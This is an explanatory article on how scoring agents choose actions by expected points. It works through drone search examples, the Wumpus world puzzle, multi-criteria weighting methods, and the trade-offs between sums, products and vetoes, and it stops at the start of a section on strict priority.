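# Choosing actions by points: agents that work toward a net positive mission score

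## Scoring actions instead of following fixed rules

A scoring agent is a decision system that chooses the action whose results have the highest expected point total. The agent may be a drone, a character in a video game or a program that steers a language model. Its designer lists the results that matter for the mission, such as finding a person or using up a minute, and assigns positive points to wanted results and negative points to unwanted ones. The agent keeps a running total of these points, and a mission is net positive if the total is above zero at the end. A rule-based agent instead follows instructions that its designer wrote in the form "in this situation, do this", carrying out whichever one fits.

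People weighed reasons by number long before computers. In September 1772 Benjamin Franklin wrote to the chemist Joseph Priestley, who was deciding whether to take a new post, and described a method he called "moral or prudential algebra". Over three or four days, Franklin would list the reasons for and against a step in two columns. He then estimated the weight of each reason and struck out groups that balanced, such as one reason in favour and two lighter ones against. The remaining reasons decided the matter. Franklin's method didn't use probabilities, which came from the mathematics of gambling. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if to maximize the expected value of a numerical scale, which they called utility. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program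 improves by trial and error, extended the idea to sequences of actions. The program collects points, called rewards, after each step and learns to make their sum large. The sum over a whole mission is called the return. Game designers adopted scoring for practical reasons. In *The Sims* (2000), each possible action received a score based on a character's current need for food or rest and how well a nearby object would satisfy it, and the scores determined what the character did next.

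### The loop, and a search drone

At every decision a scoring agent goes through the same steps:

1. List the actions available now.
2. Predict the possible results of each action, with a probability for each result.
3. Turn each result into points, using the designer's table.
4. Multiply the points by the probabilities and add them up.
5. Carry out the action with the highest sum.
6. Observe what happened, add the points actually gained or lost to the running total, and begin again.

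The fourth step gives the expected value of an action, which is the average number of points it would earn if the agent could repeat it many times in the same circumstances. A 30% chance of 100 points has an expected value of 30, although each attempt earns either 100 points or none.

For example, a drone might be looking for a missing person. Its designer has assigned +100 points for finding the person, −1 for every minute and −200 for losing the drone. The drone can choose from three actions.

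| Action | Minutes | Chance of a find | Chance of losing the drone | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the field | 10 | 30% | 0% | 30 − 10 = +20 |
| Search the gorge | 15 | 60% | 10% | 60 − 20 − 15 = +25 |
| Return to base | 5 | 0% | 0% | −5 |

The scorer picks the gorge because its average score is five points higher, but the two options have very different spreads of outcomes. If a crash always comes before a find, ten flights into the gorge would on average end six times at +85, three times at −15 and once at −215. Ten searches of the field would on average end three times at +90 and seven times at −10. An agent that compares only expected values ignores this difference, so a designer who especially wants to avoid the −215 has to reflect that in the points.

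If the drone searches the gorge, survives and finds nothing, its running total is −15 and the forecast changes. At the start, a search of the gorge had a 60% chance of success, a search of the field had a 30% chance, and there was a 10% chance that neither would succeed. With the gorge eliminated, the field accounts for 30 of the remaining 40 percentage points, or 75%, so searching it is now worth 75 − 10 = +65. Planners for real drones update their forecasts in the same way. *Maximizing Detection Probability in UAV Search Missions using Random-Key Optimizers* (2026) describes a fleet that works from a map giving each cell a probability of containing the target. When a drone visits a cell and finds nothing, that cell's probability drops to near zero, and the next round of planning uses the updated map.

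The −15 has no bearing on what the drone should do next, because every option starts from it. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general form of this point. If later points count as much as earlier ones, the changes from step to step add up to the final total minus the current total. Ranking actions by the points still to come therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the final total. (An agent whose only aim is to finish above zero is a different case, since for that agent the −15 does matter.)

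Reinforcement learning usually allows later points to count for less. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the standard objective as the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next, and γ a discount factor, normally between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 the formula is the plain sum that the drone uses. At γ = 0.9, a find ten steps away counts for about 35 points instead of 100.

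The entries in the drone's toy point table have counterparts in working systems. The drone loses points each minute because the person's chance of survival falls over time. For the same reason, *ASAR* (2025), a path planner for search and rescue, looks for the route with the shortest expected time to detection. The planner for drone fleets lets its operator adjust a cost function to favor safer or shorter paths, much as a designer might raise or lower the −200 in the table. *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling* (2026), a study of searches for people who have fallen overboard, added the probability of the person being at each point to the cost function. The drone then covered a fixed area faster because the new function steered it away from places it had already visited.

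### What a fixed rule does instead

The standard classroom example of a rule-based agent is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. Roli's *Intelligent agents* gives its rules in a short table: if the square is dirty, suck; if A is clean, go right; if B is clean, go left. The rules use no forecasts or points. Doing nothing is one of the machine's possible actions, but no rule selects it, so the machine moves back and forth forever between two clean squares. A scoring agent that lost a point for each move would stay still once both squares were clean.

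For the search drone, the matching rule might be "return in high wind". PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, has such a rule. According to its manual, *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the operator can set a wind speed in metres per second and choose what happens above it: a warning, holding position, returning, landing or ending the flight. The default is no action. With the rule set to "return", the drone flies home with a score of −5 whether the chance of finding the person in the gorge is 60% or 99%.

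The scorer can also turn back in high wind, but wind affects its scores only by changing the forecasts. If p is the chance of losing the drone in the gorge, searching the gorge is worth 60 − 15 − 200p, or 45 − 200p. This beats the calm field's +20 when p is below 12.5%, and beats going home, which scores −5, when p is below 25%. If the wind is dangerous over the field too, searching the field becomes worse than going home once the chance of a loss there passes 12.5%. The scorer returns when both searches score below −5. The risk at which this happens depends on how promising the search is. With a 90% chance of a find in the gorge, the drone would head home only if the risk of loss there exceeded 40%.

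Fixed rules can use predictions, as a scoring agent does, but they don't weigh them against the possible gains from continuing the mission. One PX4 failsafe estimates whether the battery has just enough charge left for the flight home, and its default response is to return, however likely the drone is to find its target by searching for another minute. When two failsafes call for different responses, PX4 ranks them in a fixed order of severity and carries out the more severe one. If one calls for a return and another for a landing, the drone lands, whether it is over a meadow or a river.

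A designer of fixed rules has to think of the relevant situations beforehand. Mykel Kochenderfer, who co-wrote a textbook on decision algorithms, made this the main argument for computed decisions in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). He said that people reason badly about improbable events and about scenes where many things happen at once, and that nobody designing a self-driving car can foresee every situation on the road. A scoring agent doesn't need a separate instruction for each situation, provided that it can forecast the results of its actions and the point table covers those results.

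That proviso is hard to meet, because the scorer needs a probability for every result that carries points, and small errors can change its choice. If the true chance of losing the drone in the gorge is 13% rather than 10%, the gorge is worth +19 and the field is the better option. Few operators will have flown enough missions through a particular gorge to tell 10% from 13%. The rule needs only one wind reading, and an operator can work out before take-off exactly when it will apply.

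Some agents estimate probabilities from their own past results. *Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents through Bayesian Selection* (2025) describes a language-model agent that keeps a library of procedures and records how often each has worked. It scores each procedure much as the drone does, multiplying the chance of success by the reward and subtracting the chance of failure times the penalty for failing. It also adjusts for how relevant and how risky the procedure looks in the present situation, and adds a bonus for trying procedures whose record is still uncertain. The agent also has a fixed rule that if even the best procedure scores below a threshold, it sets the library aside and the language model reasons from scratch.

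Other systems get the estimates from the language model. *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that chooses among five actions at each step: respond, retrieve a document, call a tool, verify, or stop. It scores each action by its expected gain minus separately weighted penalties for taking another step, for uncertainty and for repeating earlier work. The team tested it on 200 questions that require combining facts from several documents. The controller scored 0.236 on F1, which measures how well an answer matches the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. Two fixed workflows that searched once or twice and then answered scored 0.163 and 0.170, and a third that searched and then verified scored 0.063.

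The controller clearly beats fixed sequences, but ReAct, a method in which the language model itself decides at each turn whether to think, search or answer, scored 0.266 without any explicit points. ReAct used about 547 tokens (the small units of text that models process) per question, against 1,294 for the controller. A stricter check for repetition reduced the controller's use to 1,157, still more than twice ReAct's. The controller's estimates seem to be its weak part. The model's forecast of gain had a correlation of only 0.15 with the final quality of the answer, and its estimate of uncertainty had almost none. Scoring does let Liu and colleagues log the components behind every choice and see whether an overlong search came from high uncertainty or from too small a penalty on resource use, which is difficult with a model that chooses without scores.

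*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) measured how much agents that use tools could gain by deciding case by case when to act and when to hold back. The baseline was to always take whichever single action does best on average. A selector with perfect knowledge would beat that rule by 0.11 on the study's utility scale and would choose a different action at 47% of decision points. The study's own controller captured 8.3% of the available gain, and a previously published rule that takes account of costs captured 2.2%. Choosing by the situation can therefore help a good deal in principle, but an agent that forecasts poorly will miss most of the benefit.

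### A complete score: the Wumpus world

The drone's table has three entries. The published table for the Wumpus world, a puzzle in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, covers a whole mission and is still short enough to check by hand. The agent enters a cave with a four-by-four grid of rooms. The cave contains a heap of gold, some bottomless pits and the Wumpus, a monster that eats anyone who enters its room. The agent notices a breeze in rooms next to a pit and a stench in rooms next to the Wumpus, and it carries one arrow. The usual points are +1000 for the gold, −1000 for death, −1 for each action and −10 for using the arrow. *More Logical Agents*, a set of course notes, awards the 1000 only if the agent leaves the cave with the gold.

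An agent that shoots the Wumpus and brings out the gold in 20 actions ends at 1000 − 20 − 10 = +970. One that falls into a pit on its twelfth action ends at −1012, and one that climbs out at once ends at −1. The agent often doesn't need to compare scores, because in a room without breeze or stench it can deduce that the neighbouring rooms are safe. It does need to compare them when the safe rooms run out. If the only way to the gold leads through a room with a 20% chance of a pit, then, ignoring the small penalty for steps, going on has an expected score of 0.8 × 1000 − 0.2 × 1000 = +600. Leaving scores roughly zero, so the agent goes on.

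Not all the published tables agree, and the most important difference is the penalty for death. *The Wumpus World Environment*, an older program for the puzzle, has the same cave, gold and monster but deducts 10,000 points for dying. The same gamble then comes to 800 − 2000 = −1200, so the agent should leave. If the agent is certain to get the gold by surviving, the usual table justifies a risk of death of up to 50%. Under the older table the limit is one in eleven, about 9%, which is less than the 20% chance of a pit that this program gives each room.

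Teachers adjust the table to suit their courses. *Jovolog assignment* deducts 5 points for the arrow and grades students' programs on their average score over many caves. It notes that an agent may do better to give up on gold that is too hard to reach. *Wumpus Rules* adds 100 points for each new room, 100 for killing the Wumpus and 100 for quitting back at the entrance. An agent can therefore gain almost 200 points without the gold by entering one new room, returning to the entrance and quitting.

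## Deciding what earns and loses points

The published Wumpus tables differ tenfold in the penalty for a death. Any of them will do for a classroom puzzle, but the designer of a real search drone needs better grounds for choosing. Decision analysts worked out a procedure in the 1970s while advising on questions such as where to build airports and power stations. According to the Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a British manual that newer guidance has since replaced, the first complete account of the procedure was Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976).

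The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, has analysts start by finding out who has a stake in the decision and listing the results that matter to them. The analysts then choose a way to measure each result and convert the measurements to a common scale, usually 0 to 100. Finally, they set weights for how much each scale counts relative to the others. Each kind of result that gets its own scale is called an attribute.

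### Listing the results

The choice of which outcomes earn or lose points depends on whose interests count. For a self-driving car, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress to the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle and the passengers' experience, as well as effects on pedestrians, other drivers and the climate. The people affected may disagree completely. *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* (Keeney, 1976) describes one hypothetical group that would sacrifice every fish in a stream for a 1,000-megawatt power plant and another that wouldn't give up 1% of them. No formula determines which group's view the points should reflect, and the Department for Communities and Local Government asks only that the analyst address the question openly.

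The Government Analysis Function also separates facts from preferences. Subject experts estimate how well each option performs, and the people responsible for the decision judge how much that performance matters. For example, an engineer can estimate the drone's chance of crashing in the gorge, but the rescue service has to decide how bad a crash would be.

Textbooks advise designers to score outcomes and leave the methods to the agent. Knox and colleagues find this advice in Russell and Norvig's textbook and, in almost the same words, in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard text on reinforcement learning. A method works only in some circumstances, but an agent scored on it gets the points in all of them. Of the 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 rewarded methods, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes.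 A penalty for changing lanes makes a car less likely to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. If the designer penalizes collisions instead, the car will change lanes whenever that reduces the risk of a collision enough. Designers have a practical reason to depart from the textbook advice, because an agent that earns points only at the end of a long mission learns slowly, and bonuses for progress can speed up its learning.

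A result that the designer leaves off the list in effect counts for zero points. Suppose the drone can reach the gorge in 14 minutes by flying low over a field of horses, or in 15 by going round. The point table has no entry for frightened horses, so the drone flies over them to gain one point. It would do the same for a hundredth of a point. The scores are the same whether the designer never thought of horses or considered them too minor to list.

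To catch such gaps, the Department for Communities and Local Government suggests grouping the attributes under headings, then checking whether any heading is missing and whether anything is missing under each one. It also advises caution about dropping an attribute just because all the current options do equally well on it, since later options may not. This matters especially for an agent, which may meet new options at every step.

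The opposite mistake is to count one result twice. Appraisals of road schemes sometimes list both the number of accidents avoided and the money saved by avoiding them. If a drone uses 2% of its battery a minute, and loses one point for each minute and one for each percentage point of battery used, it loses three points a minute in total. That may be too much, unless the remaining charge has value of its own. The Department's test is to imagine two options that are identical except on the suspect attribute. If the people responsible still prefer one of them, the attribute measures something the others don't.

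### From measurements to points

Some attributes have a natural unit, such as minutes or calls answered per hour. For others, the designer has to describe a set of levels in words, as engineers do when they grade how close a technology is to being ready for use. If there is no time for that, someone can rate each option directly from 0 to 100. The Government Analysis Function considers direct rating less rigorous because a single number mixes how well an option performs with how much people value that performance.

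A curve turns the measurement into points. The simplest is a straight line, which makes every additional unit worth the same. In an example from the Department for Communities and Local Government, a scheme that creates 200 jobs scores 0 and one that creates 1,000 scores 100, so one that creates 600 scores 50. But the first improvements are often worth more than later ones. In the Government Analysis Function's example of a crisis response service, raising capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points, but raising it from 180 to 200 adds only about 10.

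To draw such a curve, the analyst scores the worst level 0 and the best level 100, then asks people to choose a level in between so that they value improving from the worst to that level as much as improving from that level to the best. That level scores 50. Repeating the question for each half gives the levels that score 25 and 75, and straight lines between the five points are usually accurate enough.

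Two other shapes are common in point tables. A threshold awards all the points on one side of a limit and none on the other. An S-shaped curve is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The table below applies three shapes to the time a drone takes to find someone. Its S-shaped column uses the logistic formula 100 / (1 + e^((t − 30)/6)), where t is the time in minutes.

| Minutes until the find | Straight line | Threshold at 30 minutes | S-shaped |
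|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| 15 | 75 | 100 | 92 |
| 30 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 45 | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the straight line, saving 15 minutes is worth 25 points at any stage. With the threshold, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 30 is worth 100 points, and no other saving in the table is worth anything. That suits a true deadline, but a drone that can't arrive before minute 31 gains no points by hurrying. The S-shaped curve gives about 42 points for each 15-minute saving on either side of the half-hour mark and about 7 for each of the other two. It would suit a casualty whose condition is stable at first and then worsens quickly.

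Because the agent multiplies points by probabilities, the shape also determines which risks it takes. For example, a search that will certainly take 45 minutes and one that is equally likely to take 30 or 60 both score 25 on the straight line. On the S-shaped curve, the certain search scores 8 and the uncertain one still scores 25, so the drone chooses the uncertain one. Keeney expects most people to prefer certainty when choosing between a project that kills half the fish in a stream and one that has an equal chance of killing all of them or none, even though the expected loss is the same. To match that preference, the curve must give the survival of half the fish more than half the points.

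The halfway questions can't reveal attitudes to risk, because they don't involve any. When risk matters, the Government Analysis Function recommends asking people to choose between gambles and guaranteed results. Decision analysts call a curve based on those choices a utility function, and one based on questions about guaranteed results alone a value function. An agent that ranks actions by expected points needs a utility function.

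A change of unit can also make a table's scores wrong. The drone's table subtracts one point per minute. If a software update makes the flight planner report seconds and nobody changes the table, searching the field scores 30 − 600 = −570, searching the gorge scores −860, and returning to base scores −300. The drone returns to base, and would do so even if it were certain to find the person in the field.

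Scales from 0 to 100 remove the units, but the designer still has to decide what counts as 0 and 100. These can be the worst and best levels among the present options, or the worst and best that are likely to occur in any mission of that kind. According to the Department for Communities and Local Government, this choice should not affect the ranking of the options, but that is true only if the designer adjusts the weights to the range.

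### Swing weighting

Suppose a designer divides 100 points among the attributes and gives 40 to time. If the slowest option takes 60 minutes longer than the fastest, each minute is worth 40/60, or 0.67 points. If the gap is only 12 minutes, each minute is worth 3.3 points. The agent will then give up five times as many points on other attributes to save a minute, even though the designer may care about time no more than before.

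Swing weighting prevents this by asking what the move from worst to best on each attribute is worth. People imagine an option that has the worst level on everything and choose the one attribute they would most like to move to its best level. That swing gets a rating of 100. They rate the other swings against it, and the analyst scales the ratings so that the weights add up to 100. For a choice between flight plans, the answers might look like this:

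| Attribute | Worst to best | Rating of the swing | Weight | Value of one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 80 to 20 minutes | 100 | 40 | 0.67 per minute |
| Damage to the drone | £3,000 to £0 | 100 | 40 | 1.33 per £100 |
| Households disturbed | 200 to 0 | 50 | 20 | 0.10 per household |

Saving a minute here is worth as much as leaving 6.7 households undisturbed. If the plans for the next mission differ by only 12 minutes, and points are linear, the swing in time is a fifth of its former size and its rating drops to 20. The weights become roughly 12, 59 and 29, and a minute is still worth 6.7 households. If the designer had left the weight for time at 40, a minute would be worth 33 households.

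People who weight attributes by how important they sound tend to overlook how much the options differ. They may give safety a high weight even if all the options are about equally safe. The Department for Communities and Local Government gives the example of a family choosing a toaster. The father cares most about even toasting, but his daughter points out that every toaster on the shortlist is above average at it. The family gives evenness 15 points out of 100 and the £12 spread in prices 30.

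A modest error in the weights can change the winner. In an example from the current British guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5. Raising the weight of one criterion from 50% to 60%, and taking five points from each of two others, puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. (This works with a score of 80 for C on the first criterion. An earlier table in the same guidance has 40, and with that score A would stay ahead.)

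### When points can be added separately

Adding the weighted scores makes sense only if an improvement on one attribute is worth the same whatever happens on the others. This requires preferential independence, which means that the amount of one attribute people would give up for more of another doesn't depend on the level of a third. The Government Analysis Function tells analysts to listen for the answer "it depends". If someone can't score one attribute before hearing about another, the condition probably doesn't hold.

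Attributes can rise and fall together and still meet the condition. Cars with better interiors usually cost more, as the Department for Communities and Local Government points out, yet most people want a nicer interior whatever the price and a lower price whatever the interior. Under the stricter 2024 guidance, criteria should have no causal link between them. Adding scores doesn't require that, although a causal link is a good reason to check for double counting.

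The condition fails when results are useful mainly in combination. Suppose a medic alone at an accident is worth 10 points because she can do little without equipment, and a medical kit alone is worth 10 because nobody there knows how to use most of it. Together they are worth 100, but adding their separate scores gives 20. Changing the two scores doesn't help. If each is set to 50, the pair totals 100, but a medic without a kit is then scored at 50 instead of 10.

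The error leads to bad decisions. If the kit is already at the scene, a medic adds 90 points. Fetching her takes 30 minutes and loses a point per minute, so the trip is worth 90 − 30 = +60. The adding agent values her at 10, scores the trip at 10 − 30 = −20 and doesn't go. Fetching a medic is worth up to 10 minutes without the kit and up to 90 with it, so the trade-off between medic and minutes depends on a third attribute, the kit.

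The Department suggests merging attributes that depend on each other. The table could have a single attribute called "medical care at the scene", worth 0 points for neither, 10 for one and 100 for both. Another remedy is to veto any option that falls below a minimum level.

Under risk, addition requires a stronger condition, called additive independence. People must care only about the chance of each result, not about which results occur together. Suppose one plan has a 50% chance of delivering both the medic and the kit, and otherwise delivers neither. A second plan always delivers exactly one of them, with a 50% chance of each. The medic and the kit each have a 50% chance of arriving under either plan, so an adding agent scores each plan at 10. With the true values, the first plan is worth 50 and the second is worth 10.

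Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, gives a theorem on when the correct total score is either a weighted sum or a formula that also contains products. An attribute is utility independent of the others if people's preferences among gambles on it stay the same whatever the fixed levels of the others. With three or more attributes, one attribute must be utility independent of the rest, and its trade-offs with each other attribute must not depend on the remaining ones. With two attributes, it is enough that each is utility independent of the other.

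To find out which formula applies, the analyst assigns 0 to the outcome with every attribute at its worst and 1 to the outcome with every attribute at its best. She then scores each attribute at its best with all the others at their worst. If these scores add up to 1, the weighted sum is correct. The medic and the kit score 0.1 each, for a total of 0.2, so the weighted sum is wrong for them. Two rescue helicopters, either of which could do nearly the whole job, might score 0.9 each, for a total of 1.8. Addition is wrong here for the opposite reason, since the second helicopter adds little once the first has arrived.

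Keeney argues that these simple formulas can be good approximations even where the conditions don't hold exactly. That is reasonable for many attributes, but a table that values the medic at 10 points instead of 90 is too inaccurate to count as an approximation. Preferences can also be dependent in ordinary management problems. The Department for Communities and Local Government describes an early study in which Keeney questioned professionals at a blood bank about not having a patient's blood type in stock and about throwing away expired blood. Their preferences about the two weren't independent, so he needed a more complicated formula than a sum.

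### Where the weights come from

Designers often set the weights by hand, as the Wumpus teachers did. This takes minutes and anyone can read the result, but the numbers may rest only on the designer's intuition. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a points table fits the interests of the people affected. In their experience, designers of driving agents commonly train an agent on a candidate table, watch how it drives and consider whether the table caused any behavior they dislike.

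Trade-off questions help the people responsible judge whether each number is right. Ignoring minutes, if a find earns the drone 100 points and a crash loses it 200, a mission with a two-thirds chance of a find and a one-third chance of losing the drone is worth the same as staying at base. If the rescue service would want at least a 90% chance of a find, against a 10% chance of a loss, before sending the drone, the crash penalty should be 900, because 0.9 × 100 = 0.1 × 900. The gorge is then worth 60 − 90 − 15 = −45, so the drone searches the field.

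The Government Analysis Function notes that when people are asked such questions again, they give much the same order of preference but less consistent ratings of strength, so analysts ask for the order first. Some methods have people describe each difference in words instead of numbers, from "very weak" to "extreme", and a computer program works out scores that fit all the answers. In a group, the Department for Communities and Local Government has everyone write down a weight before any discussion. Those with the highest and lowest figures explain their reasons, and the people accountable for the decision then choose the weight. If the group still can't agree, the analyst can carry two sets of weights forward, since both may favour the same option.

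Ranking the swings may be enough for a shortlist. Ward Edwards and Hutton Barron proposed a formula that turns the ranking into weights, which for three attributes are 61%, 28% and 11%. In simulations that the Department cites, the formula picked the best option between 75% and 85% of the time, and when it missed, the chosen option scored only 2% less on average. Those figures describe the average case, so they are not very reassuring if one of the attributes is a rare disaster.

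Trade-off questions can also produce a model detailed enough to compare with people's choices. Keeney describes a study by Yntema and Klem, who asked 20 US Air Force pilots about the safety of landings that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. The researchers built a formula for each pilot, with a curve for each attribute and eight constants to combine the curves. Each pilot then chose the better situation in each of 40 pairs. The researchers compared these choices with the formula's predictions and judged the results satisfactory.

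The third source is people's choices between pairs of options. A program looks for the weights that best explain which options they picked. A common model gives the chance of choosing option A over option B as 1 / (1 + e^−(S_A − S_B)), where S is an option's score. Under this model, people choose each of two equally scored options half the time, and they choose an option with a one-point lead 73% of the time. If people split evenly between a plan that saves 10 minutes and one that disturbs 67 fewer households, the program gives the two advantages the same number of points. Developers of language models use this method to learn how to score answers from people's choices between pairs.

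Learning from comparisons suits cases where people can recognize a better result but can't say what a minute or a household is worth. However, the program also learns people's mistakes in choosing, and what it learns depends heavily on which pairs they see. If every plan in the data disturbs about the same number of households, the choices don't show what a household is worth, and the program may leave its weight near zero. The horses are then unprotected again, even though they are on the list. Trade-off questions are safer for rare or very harmful results, because the analyst can ask about them directly instead of waiting for them to appear in the data.

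## Combining points: sums, products, vetoes and priorities

Once every attribute has a scale and a weight, the agent must combine the scores to rank its options. Most systems use a weighted sum, multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results. In the swing-weighting example, time and damage each had a weight of 40% and disturbed households had 20%. A plan with the best scores for time and damage and the worst for households gets 0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. A plan that scores 70 on all three gets 70. The agent therefore picks the first plan, which disturbs all 200 households.

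When good scores on some attributes make up for a bad score on another, decision analysts call it compensation. Designers usually want some compensation, because without it an agent couldn't choose between a fast plan and a quiet one. But a weighted sum allows compensation at the same rate however bad the worst score gets. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, raise this objection to training language models on a single sum of helpfulness, safety and other values, where a high enough helpfulness score can hide a severe safety violation.

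### Options that no weights select

A weighted sum also makes some reasonable options impossible to choose. Suppose a drone carries supplies for two groups of stranded hikers on opposite sides of a ridge, and each group's outcome gets a score from 0 to 10. The drone can give everything to the first group, for scores of (10, 0), or everything to the second, for (0, 10). It can also visit both, but crossing the ridge uses so much battery that it has to carry less, so the scores are (4, 4).

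If the first group has weight w and the second has 1 − w, the three plans score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. The larger of the first two scores is always at least 5, so no weight makes the drone choose the shared delivery, even if the designer thinks it is the fairest plan. If the shared delivery had scored (6, 6), it would have won for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

On a graph with one group's score on each axis, the plan at (4, 4) lies below the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), which passes through (5, 5). A plan at (6, 6) would lie above it. Neither (10, 0) nor (0, 10) is better than (4, 4) for both groups, so (4, 4) is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other option improves one attribute without making another worse. The Pareto optimal options together form the Pareto front, and a weighted sum never selects the options where the front bends inward, such as (4, 4).

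Other formulas can pick the shared delivery:

| Plan | Weighted sum, equal weights | Product | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group only (10, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Second group only (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared delivery (4, 4) | 4 | 16 | 4 |

The Chebyshev method, which is related to the method in the last column, measures how far each option falls short of the best possible score on each attribute. It multiplies the shortfalls by weights and picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights and an ideal of (10, 10), the largest shortfall is 6 for the shared delivery and 10 for each of the others, so the method picks the shared delivery. Methods of this type can in principle reach any point on the front, according to *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues, 2026),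 a study of route planning for robots. However, a designer can't easily tell which weights will produce which trade-off.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested both formulas on a problem whose front bends inward. A submarine loses a point for every step, and the more valuable treasures lie farther away. They trained agents with 11 settings of the weights and compared them with a method that learns a whole set of trade-offs at once. This method reached its final coverage of the front much faster, but the overall coverage was similar for all the methods. Across this and a second, larger problem, agents using either formula often lost good solutions they had already found, and they favoured some regions of the front over others. Switching to Chebyshev therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will find the missing options in practice.

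The limit matters less if the agent can choose at random and only long-run averages count. Flipping a coin between the first two delivery plans gives each group an average of 5, more than the 4 each gets from the shared delivery. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that when agents may randomize, the average results they can achieve under safety limits form a set with no inward bends. But on any given day the coin leaves one group of hikers with nothing, and only the shared delivery prevents that.

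### Multiplying scores

Game designers often rate each factor in a decision, which they call a consideration, from 0 to 1 and multiply the ratings instead of adding them. Lewis's *Choosing Effective Utility-Based Considerations* goes through the factors behind decisions in *Guild Wars 2: Heart of Thorns*, in which some characters attack mainly when their target is facing away. Such a character might rate an attack at 0.8 for distance, 0.9 for its own health and 1 for the target's turned back, giving a product of 0.72. If the target turns round, the last rating becomes 0 and so does the product.

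When scores are multiplied, a single zero works as a veto. The developer's guide *Journey into Utility AI with Unreal Engine* uses the simplest form of this veto, in which a task scores 0.5 if the character has a target and 0 if it doesn't, and a score of 0 rules the task out. Multiplication also avoids addition's bias toward actions with more factors. If an attack has eight factors and eating has two, each scored from 0 to 1, adding them gives the attack a maximum of 8 and eating a maximum of 2, while multiplying them gives both a maximum of 1.

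But products have the opposite bias, because each factor below 1 lowers the score. Ten factors of 0.9 multiply to 0.35, so an action that is very good in ten respects loses to an action with a single factor of 0.5. A designer who adds a factor to make an action more realistic also makes the character less likely to choose it. The geometric mean solves this. For ten factors, it is the tenth root of the product, which brings the 0.35 back to 0.9 and still gives 0 if any factor is 0.

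When scores are multiplied, a high factor can still compensate for a low one. Factors of 0.2 and 0.9 give 0.18, which is higher than the 0.16 from two factors of 0.4. A low factor is harder to offset in a product than in a sum, but only a zero is impossible to offset.

Products also depend on where each scale starts. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the ranking in a weighted sum, but it can change the ranking in a product. If the designer adds 10 to the hikers' scores, serving only the first group has a product of 20 × 10 = 200 and the shared delivery has 14 × 14 = 196, so the drone abandons the second group. The designer therefore has to decide what zero means on each scale before a product makes sense. Negative points cause a worse problem, since two losses of 4 multiply to +16. Multiplying a factor by a weight also doesn't make it count for more, because doubling it for every option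 doubles all the products and leaves their order unchanged. The designer has to raise the factor to a power instead.

The score for the medic and the medical kit should involve some multiplication, but a pure product would give the medic alone 0 points instead of 10. Keeney's formula, which uses both sums and products, can match the values of the medic, the kit and the pair.

### Vetoes and limits

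A designer can also state the veto directly. Suppose the rescue service forbids any search with more than a 5% chance of losing the drone. This rules out the gorge, where the chance is 10%, so the drone searches the field. It would still search the field if the chance of a find in the gorge rose to 99%, even though the original table would then score the gorge at 99 − 20 − 15 = +64 and the field at +20.

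Whether that is a strength or a weakness depends on why the service set the limit. If a crash could hit people on the ground, the service may not want the chance of a find to affect the decision at all. A penalty in a weighted sum can't ensure that. As Li and colleagues point out, an agent that treats safety as one more weighted attribute is safe only under some choices of weights. With a limit, the designer can check each plan against a stated number.

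The limit has to cover the right period. Li and colleagues distinguish limits on single steps from limits on the expected total over a whole mission. If each of 20 flights has a 1% chance of losing the drone, and the chances are independent, every flight meets a 1% limit but the chance of losing the drone at some point is 18%. A limit on the total prevents this, although it lets the agent concentrate the permitted risk in one dangerous flight.

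The agent also has to apply the veto before it compares options. If it finds the Pareto front first and then removes the unsafe options, it may discard the best safe one. For example, a safe 20-minute route would be left off the front if it were slightly worse on every attribute than an unsafe 18-minute route.

Limits can also rule out every option. A drone with a low battery in a high wind may exceed the limit whether it flies home, keeps searching or lands in the river below. The designer then needs a rule for choosing among forbidden options. Such a rule usually compares how bad they are, which brings back trade-offs. Li and colleagues prove their guarantees by assuming that some policy meets every limit with room to spare. Their main algorithms must also be given such a policy before learning starts. For a self-driving car, they suggest a cautious controller with fixed rules.

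Someone still has to choose the limit. A 5% limit allows a 4.9% risk and rules out a 5.1% risk, whatever the benefit. Choosing 5% instead of 12% also determines how many searches the service will give up to protect its drones, which is much the same judgement as setting the crash penalty, but less visible.

### Strict priority and ranked groups

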